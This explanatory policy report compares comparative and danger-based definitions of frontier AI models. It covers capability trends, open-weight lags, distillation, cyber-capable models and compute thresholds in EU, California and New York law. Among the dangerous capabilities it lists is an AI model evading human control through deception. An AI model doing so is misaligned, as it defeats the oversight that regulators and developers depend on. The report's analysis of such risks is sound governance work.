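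Publishing the evidence is harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on redacted material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points they can't check. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it showed overall.

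Evaluators can also find weaknesses in a company's reasoning without seeing all its data. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. For example, METR thought a staff survey on the use of AI models provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on nonpublic evidence, only some of which METR had seen.

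Anthropic plans to go further by placing evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things: the share of its research that AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The public would learn a good deal from these about what happens before a release, but none of them is a capability score. According to Faisal, Kaplan's proposal includes a capability score, along with auditors who could verify it on models that outsiders can't access.

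To identify the strongest model in existence, evaluators would have to run the same tests on every leading developer's unreleased models, under the same conditions and at about the same time. Evaluators with complete access to Anthropic alone couldn't tell whether OpenAI or Google had a better model.

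## Why frontier status is temporary

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B fell from second place to 169th in less than two and a half years. The leading developers kept releasing better models, and many others learned to build models as good as Meta's for much less money.

Under a definition that compares models, a model loses frontier status only when a better one appears. A company that catches up with an old leader just adds another model at that level. If the leaders stopped improving while everyone else caught up, no frontier model would lose the label, but dozens of others would gain it.

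### How fast the leaders advance

Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set records on its capability index from December 2021 to December 2025. On the fitted lines, the best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that.

Epoch AI repeated the calculation on random resamples of its data to check how much this depended on particular models. The 90% range was 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier period and 13 to 18 for the later one, so the speed-up is fairly certain. Its date is less certain and could be anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also didn't test a smooth curve, so progress may have sped up gradually. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

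Progress doesn't seem to have slowed since. Gemini 3 Pro held the record in November 2025 with 154 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 just under a year later. Epoch AI changed its method in the meantime, so the 20-point gain is only a rough sign of a further speed-up.

A lead can also be short. In Epoch AI's data for early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex took first place on 5 February with 155.9 points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed it on 19 February with 156.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro took the lead on 5 March with 157.7. Under a strict test applied continuously, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro would each have been frontier models for two weeks. Even that order is doubtful, because the uncertainty range of each score is more than ten points wide.

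### Why old levels become cheaper to reach

Training a model to a known level of capability gets cheaper partly because algorithmic efficiency improves, meaning that developers get more capability from the same amount of training compute. For example, DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the standard estimate, that took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months earlier, uses all its parameters for every token and took about 11 times as much compute. Yet DeepSeek-V3 scores 133 on Epoch AI's index, five points more than Llama 3.1 405B.

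Chips also do more calculations per dollar each year. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, estimated that cheaper hardware and more efficient algorithms together cut the cost of training a model to a given level about 1,000-fold in five years. A training run that cost $50 million would then cost $50,000. Scharre put the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at eight to nine months, which gives a 100- to 180-fold gain over five years. Cheaper hardware would have to provide the remaining factor of roughly six to ten.

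Developers can save more through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. They send the stronger model many questions and train their own model to produce similar answers. If a weak model solves a programming problem once in 200 attempts, then with reinforcement learning alone it needs about 200 attempts to produce one success to learn from. A stronger model that solves the problem half the time supplies a worked solution after about two attempts.

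Distillation helps the leader much less, because no rival has a stronger model to copy. Distillation also requires outputs from the stronger model, which that model's owner can try to cut off.

How much Chinese developers owe to distillation is disputed. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on a Chinese news site, 佘 (2026) describes a series of accusations from three US security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. Moonshot had said that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came mainly from original changes to the architecture. 佘 adds that Moonshot still improved on K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro after American companies had strengthened their defences. That improvement counts against the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. But both it and Moonshot's statement are weak evidence of how much distillation contributed, because Moonshot was describing its own work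 and better defences don't affect outputs already collected.

The cheapest way to reach a level of ability that was once at the frontier is to download an open-weight model, which requires no training. Open-weight models can spread new abilities quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

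### Why catching up and leading give different efficiency gains

"Algorithmic efficiency is improving" can refer to two quantities. Let K(C, t) be the training compute needed to reach capability C with the methods available at time t. If the best model had capability C₀ last year and has C₁ now, then

catch-up gain = K(C₀, last year) / K(C₀, now)

leading-edge gain = K(C₁, last year) / K(C₁, now)

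The catch-up gain measures how much less compute it now takes to build a model as good as last year's best. The leading-edge gain measures how much more compute the leading developers would have needed to build today's best model with last year's methods. Nobody built such a model last year, so researchers have to extrapolate the compute it would have needed from weaker models.

The gains can differ because some improvements help only at certain levels. Distillation makes it cheaper to reach C₀ when a better model already exists, but does little for whoever reaches C₁ first. A follower also knows that the target is possible and can often read how others reached it. However, a method that is useful only in very large training runs could help the leaders more.

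Even the catch-up gain, the reduction in training compute needed to match an earlier model, depends heavily on which model is the starting point. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 125 in June 2024 with about a seventh as much compute, a gain of nearly fivefold per year. From Llama 3.1 405B to DeepSeek-V3, the gain was 11-fold in five months. At that rate, it would be almost 300-fold in a year.

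The second rate reflects the inefficiency of Llama 3.1 405B more than it reflects progress. Qwen2-72B, released six weeks earlier, came within three points of it with less than a tenth of the compute. Llama 3.1 405B used a lot of compute for its score even by the standards of July 2024, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

Benchmark scores can also exaggerate the catch-up gain. A developer may train its model specifically for well-known benchmarks, or the training data may include the benchmark questions. A reasoning model may need less training compute to match an older model but use far more compute for each answer, so some of the compute has moved from training to use.

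### How far behind the followers are

The lag of open-weight models receives the most attention because their release makes a level of capability available to everyone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. The lag is the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high as the open-weight model to the day the open-weight model's weights were released.

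Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Among earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

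These lags are much shorter than the two to three years behind the frontier that Scharre forecast in 2024 for developers without access to the latest chips. US export controls are meant to keep the best chips from Chinese companies such as Moonshot. Either the chip limits constrained developers less than he assumed or the developers found savings that he hadn't counted.

Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, on its own index for most of the first half of 2026. Its previous figure, from October 2025, was three months, or about 7 points.

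Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored as well in October 2026 as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a similar range for an earlier model, GLM-5.2. AISI is the British government institute that grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. In one of AISI's simulated network attacks, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In tests of models from the first nine months of 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

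Capability takes longer to reach consumer hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, takes up about 14 gigabytes when quantised to half a byte per parameter, so it can run on a good gaming card. It came out in March 2025 and scores 131 on Epoch AI's index, one point more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was nine months older. However, quantisation could erase that one-point lead, and the score has a wide range of uncertainty.

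### Why the lags differ

How far a model lags behind the frontier depends on how close its score has to be to count as a match. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out on 20 April 2026. A closed model first passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes Gemini's score. If Kimi K2.6 counts as level with every model up to GPT-5.2 Pro, at 154.2, then the first clearly better model is GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February 2026, and the lag shrinks to two and a half months.

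Epoch AI calculates its four-month average lag with a tolerant rule, under which an open model has caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of resampled datasets. If the open model's central estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months. Six months fits the pace of progress better, because at 15.5 points a year the leaders need about that long to gain 8 points.

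The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI warns that its own estimate may be too low for the same reason.

One release can change the estimated gap between open models and the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap, almost ten months, at DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* puts the narrowest gap at about the time of DeepSeek-R1, a month later. Unlike DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 was a reasoning model.

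A single model's lag can vary with the release date and the index used to measure it. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model was available through Moonshot's API on 23 October. Using that date instead of the weights' release date shortens Raschka's lag from 64 days to 52. A different Artificial Analysis index put Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, the model Raschka used as its match, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, released the month before.

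All these figures leave out unreleased models, so the real lags could be longer. The lag on cyber tests is more useful than the overall lag for estimating how long defenders have to prepare for a new kind of cyberattack. A company choosing a model for office work should find a general index more useful.

### How long a model keeps the label

Under a 12-month allowance, a model stays at the frontier until a better one has been out for 12 months. The length of its stay depends on two dates:

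months at the frontier = 12 + (release of the first better model − release of this model)

A model that leads at release therefore keeps the label for at least a year. If a better model appears after four months, it keeps the label for 16 months. A model released three months after a better one keeps it for about nine months, and a model released more than a year after a better one never qualifies.

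In the earlier example with five invented models, B came out in month 12 with a score of 112, and C overtook it in month 18 with 120. B therefore keeps the label for 12 + 6 = 18 months and loses it in month 30. E came out in month 24 with a score of 118, when C had already been out for six months, so E also drops out in month 30, after only six months. If nobody releases another model, the list shrinks like this:

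| Month | Score needed | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 112 | B, C, D, E |
| 30 | 120 | C, D |
| 36 | 130 | D |

D then keeps the label until 12 months after someone beats it, however long that takes.

The same calculation works for real models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores higher than Llama 3.1 405B on Epoch AI's index, came out on 20 June 2024, so Llama would have lost the label on 20 June 2025, 11 months after its own release. On the index that Raschka used, a closed model had reached Ergo's score in early June 2026, so Ergo would lose the label around June 2027, a little over six months after its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro would keep it until about September 2027, or somewhat longer if Claude Fable 5.1 only equalled Kimi's score.

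In the Frontier Model Forum's version of the test, the 12-month period starts when a better model is widely deployed. A limited release, such as Anthropic's initial release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected cybersecurity defenders, wouldn't start the period for any other model.

A twelve-month lag also means a wider capability gap when progress is faster. At the pace before April 2024, a model a year behind would have trailed the leader by about 8 points on Epoch AI's index. At the later pace it would trail by 15 or 16 points, and by 20 if the leaders repeated their gain from the year ending November 2026. On a typical benchmark where the leader scores 50%, the trailing model would score about 41%, 34% and 30% at those gaps, according to the index's formula.

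When the frontier advances faster, a follower can fall further behind in capability even if its lag in months stays the same. A four-month lag meant a gap of about 3 points at the old pace and about 5 at the later one.

### What stays the same when the label goes

A model that loses frontier status keeps the same abilities and faults, so a hospital that uses it to draft discharge letters has no reason to notice. The model may even become more useful if someone fine-tunes it or connects it to better tools.

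The maker of a closed model can retire it, and may do so once it has something better to sell, but that decision is separate from the model's loss of frontier status. As AISI points out, the developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw the weights after release, and people can copy, modify and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. GLM-5.3 will therefore still be able to build cyber exploits when a hundred better models exist, although defenders may by then have fixed many of the weaknesses it can find. Whether a developer's duties should end when its model loses the frontier label is a separate question from whether the model is still near the state of the art.

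## Whether to define the category by comparison or by danger

Under a comparative definition, a model can leave the frontier category while it is still dangerous, because better models have been released. This is a flaw if a regulator wants to control the models that could do serious damage. It may not be a flaw if the regulator wants to find the models that nobody understands yet, which are often different models.

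### The argument from unfamiliarity

The best case for comparison is about what regulators don't know:

1. A model that is more capable than any before it may have abilities that nobody has yet observed in an AI model.
2. The people qualified to examine models closely can handle only a few at a time.
3. They learn most by examining the models they know least about.
4. They should therefore start with models that go beyond those they have already examined.

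To support the claim about new abilities, Anderljung and colleagues point out that a model's overall performance improves smoothly with scale, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Researchers have seen this with unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Critics reply that strict marking creates the apparent jumps. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right, and errors are independent. If a model's accuracy on each token rises from 80% to 95%, its share of correct answers rises from 11% to 60%.

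Anderljung and colleagues answer that strict marking often reflects what people care about, such as whether a sum is right. They add that nobody knows in advance which gradual measure will predict the jump. This weaker point is enough to support defining the category by comparison, because an ability that developed gradually can still surprise a regulator who wasn't measuring it.

Evaluators are scarce. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. Apollo Research, one of the better-known groups, had 15 to 20 staff. By contrast, Epoch AI's index alone ranks 248 models.

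*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* shows how a law could use this reasoning. Its definition could include an "epistemic element" that separates models whose risks regulators understand from those whose risks they don't. A model would leave the frontier category once regulators were familiar enough with it.

The paper's precedent is the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), which governs most industrial chemicals in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps a list of more than 86,000 chemicals, and any chemical not on the list is "new". A company must notify the agency at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical commercially, according to EPA's *About the TSCA Chemical Substance Inventory*. Under EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations under the Toxic Substances Control Act*, the company can't start until the agency has made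 a formal determination, and the agency can set conditions or ban production. Once the company has started production and reported it, EPA adds the chemical to the list and it becomes "existing".

The precedent also shows how such a system can fail. According to the EPA's *Basic Information for the Review of New Chemicals*, "existing" chemicals include those already in commerce when the Act passed, so a chemical can be on the list without having gone through the review for new ones. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Chemical Regulation* (2006) that the EPA had used its powers to require tests of fewer than 200 of some 62,000 such chemicals. An AI law that treated every model already on the market as familiar would repeat this mistake.

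Reviews also take time. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines for both new and existing chemicals since 2016. AI evaluators would have to work much faster, since a model can lose first place within two weeks.

It is also harder to tell whether a model is new than whether a chemical is. The EPA can look up a chemical by its molecular identity. But two models with completely different parameters may behave almost alike, and a little fine-tuning can give a familiar model a new skill. The Institute for Law & AI's paper acknowledges that regulators would probably need either a proxy for unfamiliarity or the power to classify models case by case.

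Rank is a possible but imperfect stand-in for unfamiliarity. A model with an unusual design may be poorly understood even if it is weaker than the leaders, which is why Shevlane and colleagues made novelty a separate condition. People also keep discovering things about old models. Users found that some models solve problems much better when asked to reason step by step. Years after GPT-3's release, another user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. The argument from unfamiliarity therefore supports examining a record-setting model, but not stopping as soon as another model overtakes it.

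### Definitions based on danger

The definition by Anderljung and colleagues turns on whether a model could pose severe risks to public safety. They have in mind significant physical harm or global disruption of key social functions, harm so serious that remedies after the event would not be enough. Their examples of dangerous capabilities are:

- enabling a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons;
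- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, with little instruction from the user;
- carrying out cyberattacks that could cause catastrophic harm;
- evading human control through deception.

The word "could" extends the definition to untested models, because the paper's proposed rules start before training. But someone then has to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before knowing whether the rules apply. For this reason, some of the paper's authors preferred a comparative definition that would cover any development aimed at new and broad AI capabilities.

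President Biden's Executive Order 14110 described a "dual-use foundation model" in similar terms. The model had to be general-purpose and perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order's examples were weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks and evading human control. A model also qualified if it "could be easily modified" to perform at that level, and safeguards against misuse, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, did not exempt it.

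Comparison and danger require different measurements:

| Question | What evaluators need | When they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model near the state of the art? | Its scores and other models' scores on the same tests | After training; before that, only a forecast |
| Does it have a dangerous ability? | Tests of specific skills, with good tools and a serious attempt to bring the skill out | After training, though users may discover more later |
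| How much risk does it create? | Estimates of who would misuse it, how often they would succeed and how much harm would follow | Only roughly, and the answer changes as defences change |

None of these questions has a certain answer before training. A law that applies during development therefore has to rely on something the developer can plan, such as training compute. Compute is a stand-in for capability, which is itself a stand-in for risk, so a rule based on compute can be a poor match for the risk it is meant to address.

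A public safety law is ultimately meant to reduce risk, but risk is the hardest of the three to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries set numerical limits. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can estimate with anything like that precision the chance that a language model will contribute to a biological attack. The paper recommends that, for now, companies base their decisions mainly on dangerous capabilities.

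Even a list of dangerous capabilities requires judgement. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that an expert regulator could write and revise the list, but they warn that regulators might gradually extend it and overburden developers. Many capabilities on such a list also have legitimate uses. The ability to find weaknesses in software, for instance, helps the people who repair them as well as attackers.

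### Four cases

To see where the definitions disagree, suppose that one score measures capability and that every model scoring 150 or more is dangerous. The leading models reach 150 in month 0 and gain 15 points a year. The comparative definition includes models up to a year behind the leaders.

| Month | Best score | Score needed for frontier status | Harmless models in the category | Dangerous models outside it |
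|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 135 | Scores from 135 up to 150 | None |
| 12 | 165 | 150 | None | None |
| 24 | 180 | 165 | None | Scores from 150 up to 165 |
| 36 | 195 | 180 | None | Scores from 150 up to 180 |

The two definitions cover exactly the same models only in month 12. Before then, the comparative definition includes harmless models, and afterwards it leaves out a growing number of dangerous ones each year. A model can be better at hacking than at biology, so danger doesn't begin at a single point on a general scale, but the same problem arises for each dangerous skill.

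A model can lose frontier status while remaining dangerous. For example, a model might lead the field with 155 points in month 4, when evaluators find that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If the threshold for frontier status passes 155 in month 16, the model drops out of the category, although it can still give the same guidance. Danger is the better test here, because the reason for the safeguards hasn't changed. Comparison would help only in choosing what to evaluate next, since evaluators already know what this model can do.

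A record-setting model with no dangerous ability is harder to judge, because it matters whether anyone has tested it yet. Suppose it leads because it is exceptionally good at translation and mathematics. Until someone tests it, nobody knows that it is harmless, so it makes sense to select it for examination by comparing it with other models. The definition used by Anderljung and colleagues would probably include it too, but only because they treat an advance in the state of the art as a sign of possible danger.

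If thorough tests find nothing dangerous in a model, danger becomes a better criterion than comparison with the state of the art, because strict safeguards would inconvenience the model's users and protect nobody. But evaluators can miss an ability, and new tools can give the model one, so the developer should have to repeat the tests from time to time.

The third case is a weaker model with open weights, such as GLM-5.3, which trails the best closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months. It would fail a test that required it to match the best models. It could pass a test that allowed a one-year lag, but a similar model released a little later would not. Defining the category by danger works better here because the harm an attacker could do with the model depends on its skill at hacking, whatever its rank.

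Open weights also make it important to apply the test before release. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that small teams can cheaply remove some safeguards once they have a model's weights. The executive order's wording suits this case well because it covered what a model could do after easy modification.

A definition based on danger may also need a comparison, but with the models that anyone can already get rather than the best model in existence. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, another release would add little danger, because attackers could use the existing model. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that regulators consider "counterfactual" harm, meaning harm that would not have happened without the model in question.

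In the fourth case, every leading model is dangerous, as in month 24 of the example. A strict comparison would select only the best model, and even a year's allowance would leave out dangerous models scoring between 150 and 165. Defining the category by danger better identifies which models need safeguards.

A fixed capability threshold also becomes harder to administer over time, because the cost of reaching it keeps falling. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. They argue that rules tied to a fixed capability would cover smaller and smaller developers and might eventually cover individual citizens, which would be impractical and undesirable. Rules tied to relative performance could remain workable for longer, though they would need other protections alongside them.

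In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner illustrates the problem with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which a bomb requires less uranium each year. At first, governments can watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In such a period, evaluators can still use comparison to decide where to look for the next danger, but not to decide which older models are safe to ignore.

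### Whether society adapts to old capabilities

Supporters of a purely comparative definition can reply that old capabilities become less dangerous as society adapts to them. By the time a model loses frontier status, defenders have had a year or more to prepare and have better models to help them.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why defenders might keep an advantage. As training becomes more efficient, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the "access effect"), and every developer gets better performance for the same money (the "performance effect").

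Suppose that a dangerous ability costs $1 billion to develop and that training costs fall tenfold every two years. The company Mosaic claimed roughly that fall for GPT-3's level of performance between 2020 and 2022. A developer with $100 million could afford the ability after two years, and one with $10 million after four. But a leader that still spends $1 billion could, after two years, build a model that would originally have cost $10 billion. The leader might use that model to find and repair weaknesses in software before anyone with a weaker model could exploit them.

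Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use this time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or help power companies improve their security, and many of these measures don't require AI. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society can intervene at several stages. To limit harm from AI-written phishing emails, for example, a company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train employees to recognise the emails, and restrict access to sensitive files so that one mistake does less damage.

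Some evidence suggests that this works. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe earlier programs that found software weaknesses on a scale no human could match. These programs were free to download, yet they became standard tools for defenders, who had better access to the systems under test. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a time when the first internet worms spread, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

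Adaptation has several limits, and Pilz and colleagues identify most of them:

- **Some fields favour the attacker.** Even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one.
- **The leaders' advantage can shrink.** If better models stop being more useful for a task, followers catch up. The leaders may still be able to run more copies of their models.
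- **Some attackers are close behind.** A hostile government can train a much better model than a lone criminal can.
- **A release of weights is sudden and irreversible.** It gives everyone the capability at once and ends the period in which only the leaders have it.
- **Defenders may need permission.** An AI system that protects a network may need access to sensitive data and the authority to act without waiting for a human.

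Defenders can also have little time to prepare. GLM-5.3 showed skill at cyberattacks only about five months after Claude Mythos Preview did. A hospital that needs two years to replace vulnerable equipment would still be exposed long afterwards. Toner adds that a new technique could suddenly make models already in wide use much better at hacking, leaving defenders with no warning.

In the four-case example, adaptation would raise the score at which a model becomes dangerous. If that score rose from 150 to 165 between months 12 and 24, a comparative definition would still cover every dangerous model in month 24. A purely comparative definition thus protects the public only if defences improve as fast as the leading models. That may happen for some kinds of cyberattack, where a software company can send a fix to millions of machines, but it is much less likely for biological weapons. Releasing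 a better model doesn't itself improve defences, so it is a poor signal that the older model's safeguards can end.

### Comparison for selection, findings for safeguards

Regulators don't have to use one test for everything. Koessler and colleagues propose using training compute as a first filter, to find models that deserve a closer look. Dangerous capabilities would then trigger safeguards, and judgements about acceptable risk would help to decide which capabilities count. A comparative test could do the filtering instead of compute or together with it:

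1. A developer plans a model that it expects to be more capable than those evaluators have examined, and notifies the regulator.
2. Evaluators test the model for dangerous abilities before its release.
3. If they find none, the developer can release it with few restrictions and repeat a lighter assessment regularly. Anderljung and colleagues suggest every three months as an example.
4. If they find a dangerous ability, the developer has to add safeguards, such as monitoring for misuse, stronger protection against theft, or keeping the weights private.
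5. The safeguards remain until a review finds that the risk is acceptable without them, even if many better models have appeared.

To decide which model abilities trigger safeguards, a regulator could start with a limit on risk, such as the largest acceptable increase in the chance that a terrorist group acquires a biological weapon. Experts would then work backwards to the abilities that might push the risk over that limit. Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions but not settle them, partly because the estimates are unreliable and partly because companies would have a reason to make them look low. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits.

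Chemical regulation already separates selection from safeguards in this way. Newness triggers the EPA's review, but restrictions can continue after a chemical joins the list, which marks the restricted chemicals. The EPA's *Recent Activities for the New Chemicals Program* reports that in November 2025 the agency issued final rules requiring companies to notify it before using certain chemicals under specified conditions, although those chemicals had already been the subject of new-chemical notices.

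Selection by comparison can still miss a model that reaches a level evaluators know to be dangerous while far behind the current leaders. Anderljung and colleagues describe one way to catch such models, which is to compare new models with the most capable model that evaluators have found not to be dangerous. If that model scores 145, a new model expected to score 155 would need examination even in month 36, when the best score is 195 and frontier status requires 180.

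This version has weaknesses too. A model that scores 140 could still be dangerous if its developer used a new method or unusual data, and a regulator might struggle to tell important differences from trivial ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest separate risk thresholds, and passing any one of them would bring a model into scope. This would help with models that score poorly overall but excel at something dangerous.

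Under the combined approach, some duties would end when a model became familiar and others would last longer. Once evaluators understand a model well, its developer shouldn't have to pay for the same full examination again. But if the model is dangerous, the developer should keep monitoring its use for as long as it sells access. After retiring the model, the developer still has to protect the weights from theft. The developer of an open-weight model has to meet its most important duties before release, while it still controls the weights.

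Safeguards should also be temporary. Toner supports short delays that give defenders time, but thinks that trying to contain dangerous capabilities indefinitely would be ineffective and invasive. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that restrictions can delay their spread by at most a few months, and that enforcing them for longer would require much more intrusive controls, such as licences for new models and limits on open weights.

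These are strong objections to permanent restrictions, especially on small developers. When anyone can download a model with the same dangerous ability, forcing one company to keep its safeguards protects few people. The danger may still be as great as ever, and the remaining protection has to come from better defences, which someone has to pay for.

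## How laws turn a moving comparison into a workable rule

A company that can be fined under a rule needs to know whether the rule applies to it, ideally before it spends $100 million on training a model. If the rule depends on a comparison with the best existing models, the company can't know that before training, because it can only forecast its own model's score and doesn't know what its rivals will have released by the time it finishes.

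Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have dealt with the moving comparison by writing a fixed threshold of training compute into law. Companies can apply such a rule without knowing anything about each other's models. But the threshold stays the same while the frontier moves, so it has to be revised or supplemented for the law to keep covering the same kind of model.

### Why lawmakers use training compute

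A developer can estimate its training compute from the size of the model and the number of tokens, or from the chips it plans to use:

training compute ≈ number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × training time in seconds

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 chips, each with a top speed of roughly 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, together they performed 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and needed about ten weeks to reach the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP Meta had planned. At the same average speed, 100,000 such chips would pass 10^26 FLOP after about 29 days, so a company that books them for three months of training knows before it starts that the run would cross a threshold of 10^26.

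The threshold is also high enough that most small developers don't have to do the calculation. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, those 29 days cost about $140 million, so a university laboratory can be sure it is below the threshold without legal advice.

Because compute is only a stand-in for capability, Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators update the thresholds and use other measures alongside them as the technology changes.

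A law also has to specify which calculations count toward its threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model crosses California's threshold of 10^26 during reinforcement learning. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

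### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Effect of exceeding it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, but its provider can contest the classification | In force; the Commission can impose fines |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The model is a "frontier model", with further duties for developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
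| New York's amended RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar to California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In the European Union, a model's legal category depends on whether it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will.

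Under Article 52, the provider can argue with that notification that its model, exceptionally, doesn't pose systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the category. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers criteria such as benchmark results, the number of parameters and the number of business users.

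The presumption therefore mainly decides who has to make the case. The provider has to persuade the Commission that a model above 10^25 FLOP doesn't belong in the category, while the Commission has to justify including a model below that threshold. This lets the EU correct cases where a model was wrongly included or excluded, but only one model at a time, and only if somebody presents the evidence.

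California's SB 53 sets a fixed numerical threshold. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its benchmark scores.

The duties depend on the company's revenue. Every frontier developer has to publish basic information about each new frontier model when deploying it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". It also has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, summarise its risk assessments for each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of any risks from using its models internally.

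The definition applies from the start of training, because it covers a developer that "intends to use" enough compute. It excludes most companies that adapt somebody else's model. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model is not a frontier developer, even if the model's maker used 10^27 operations, because the hospital used very little compute.

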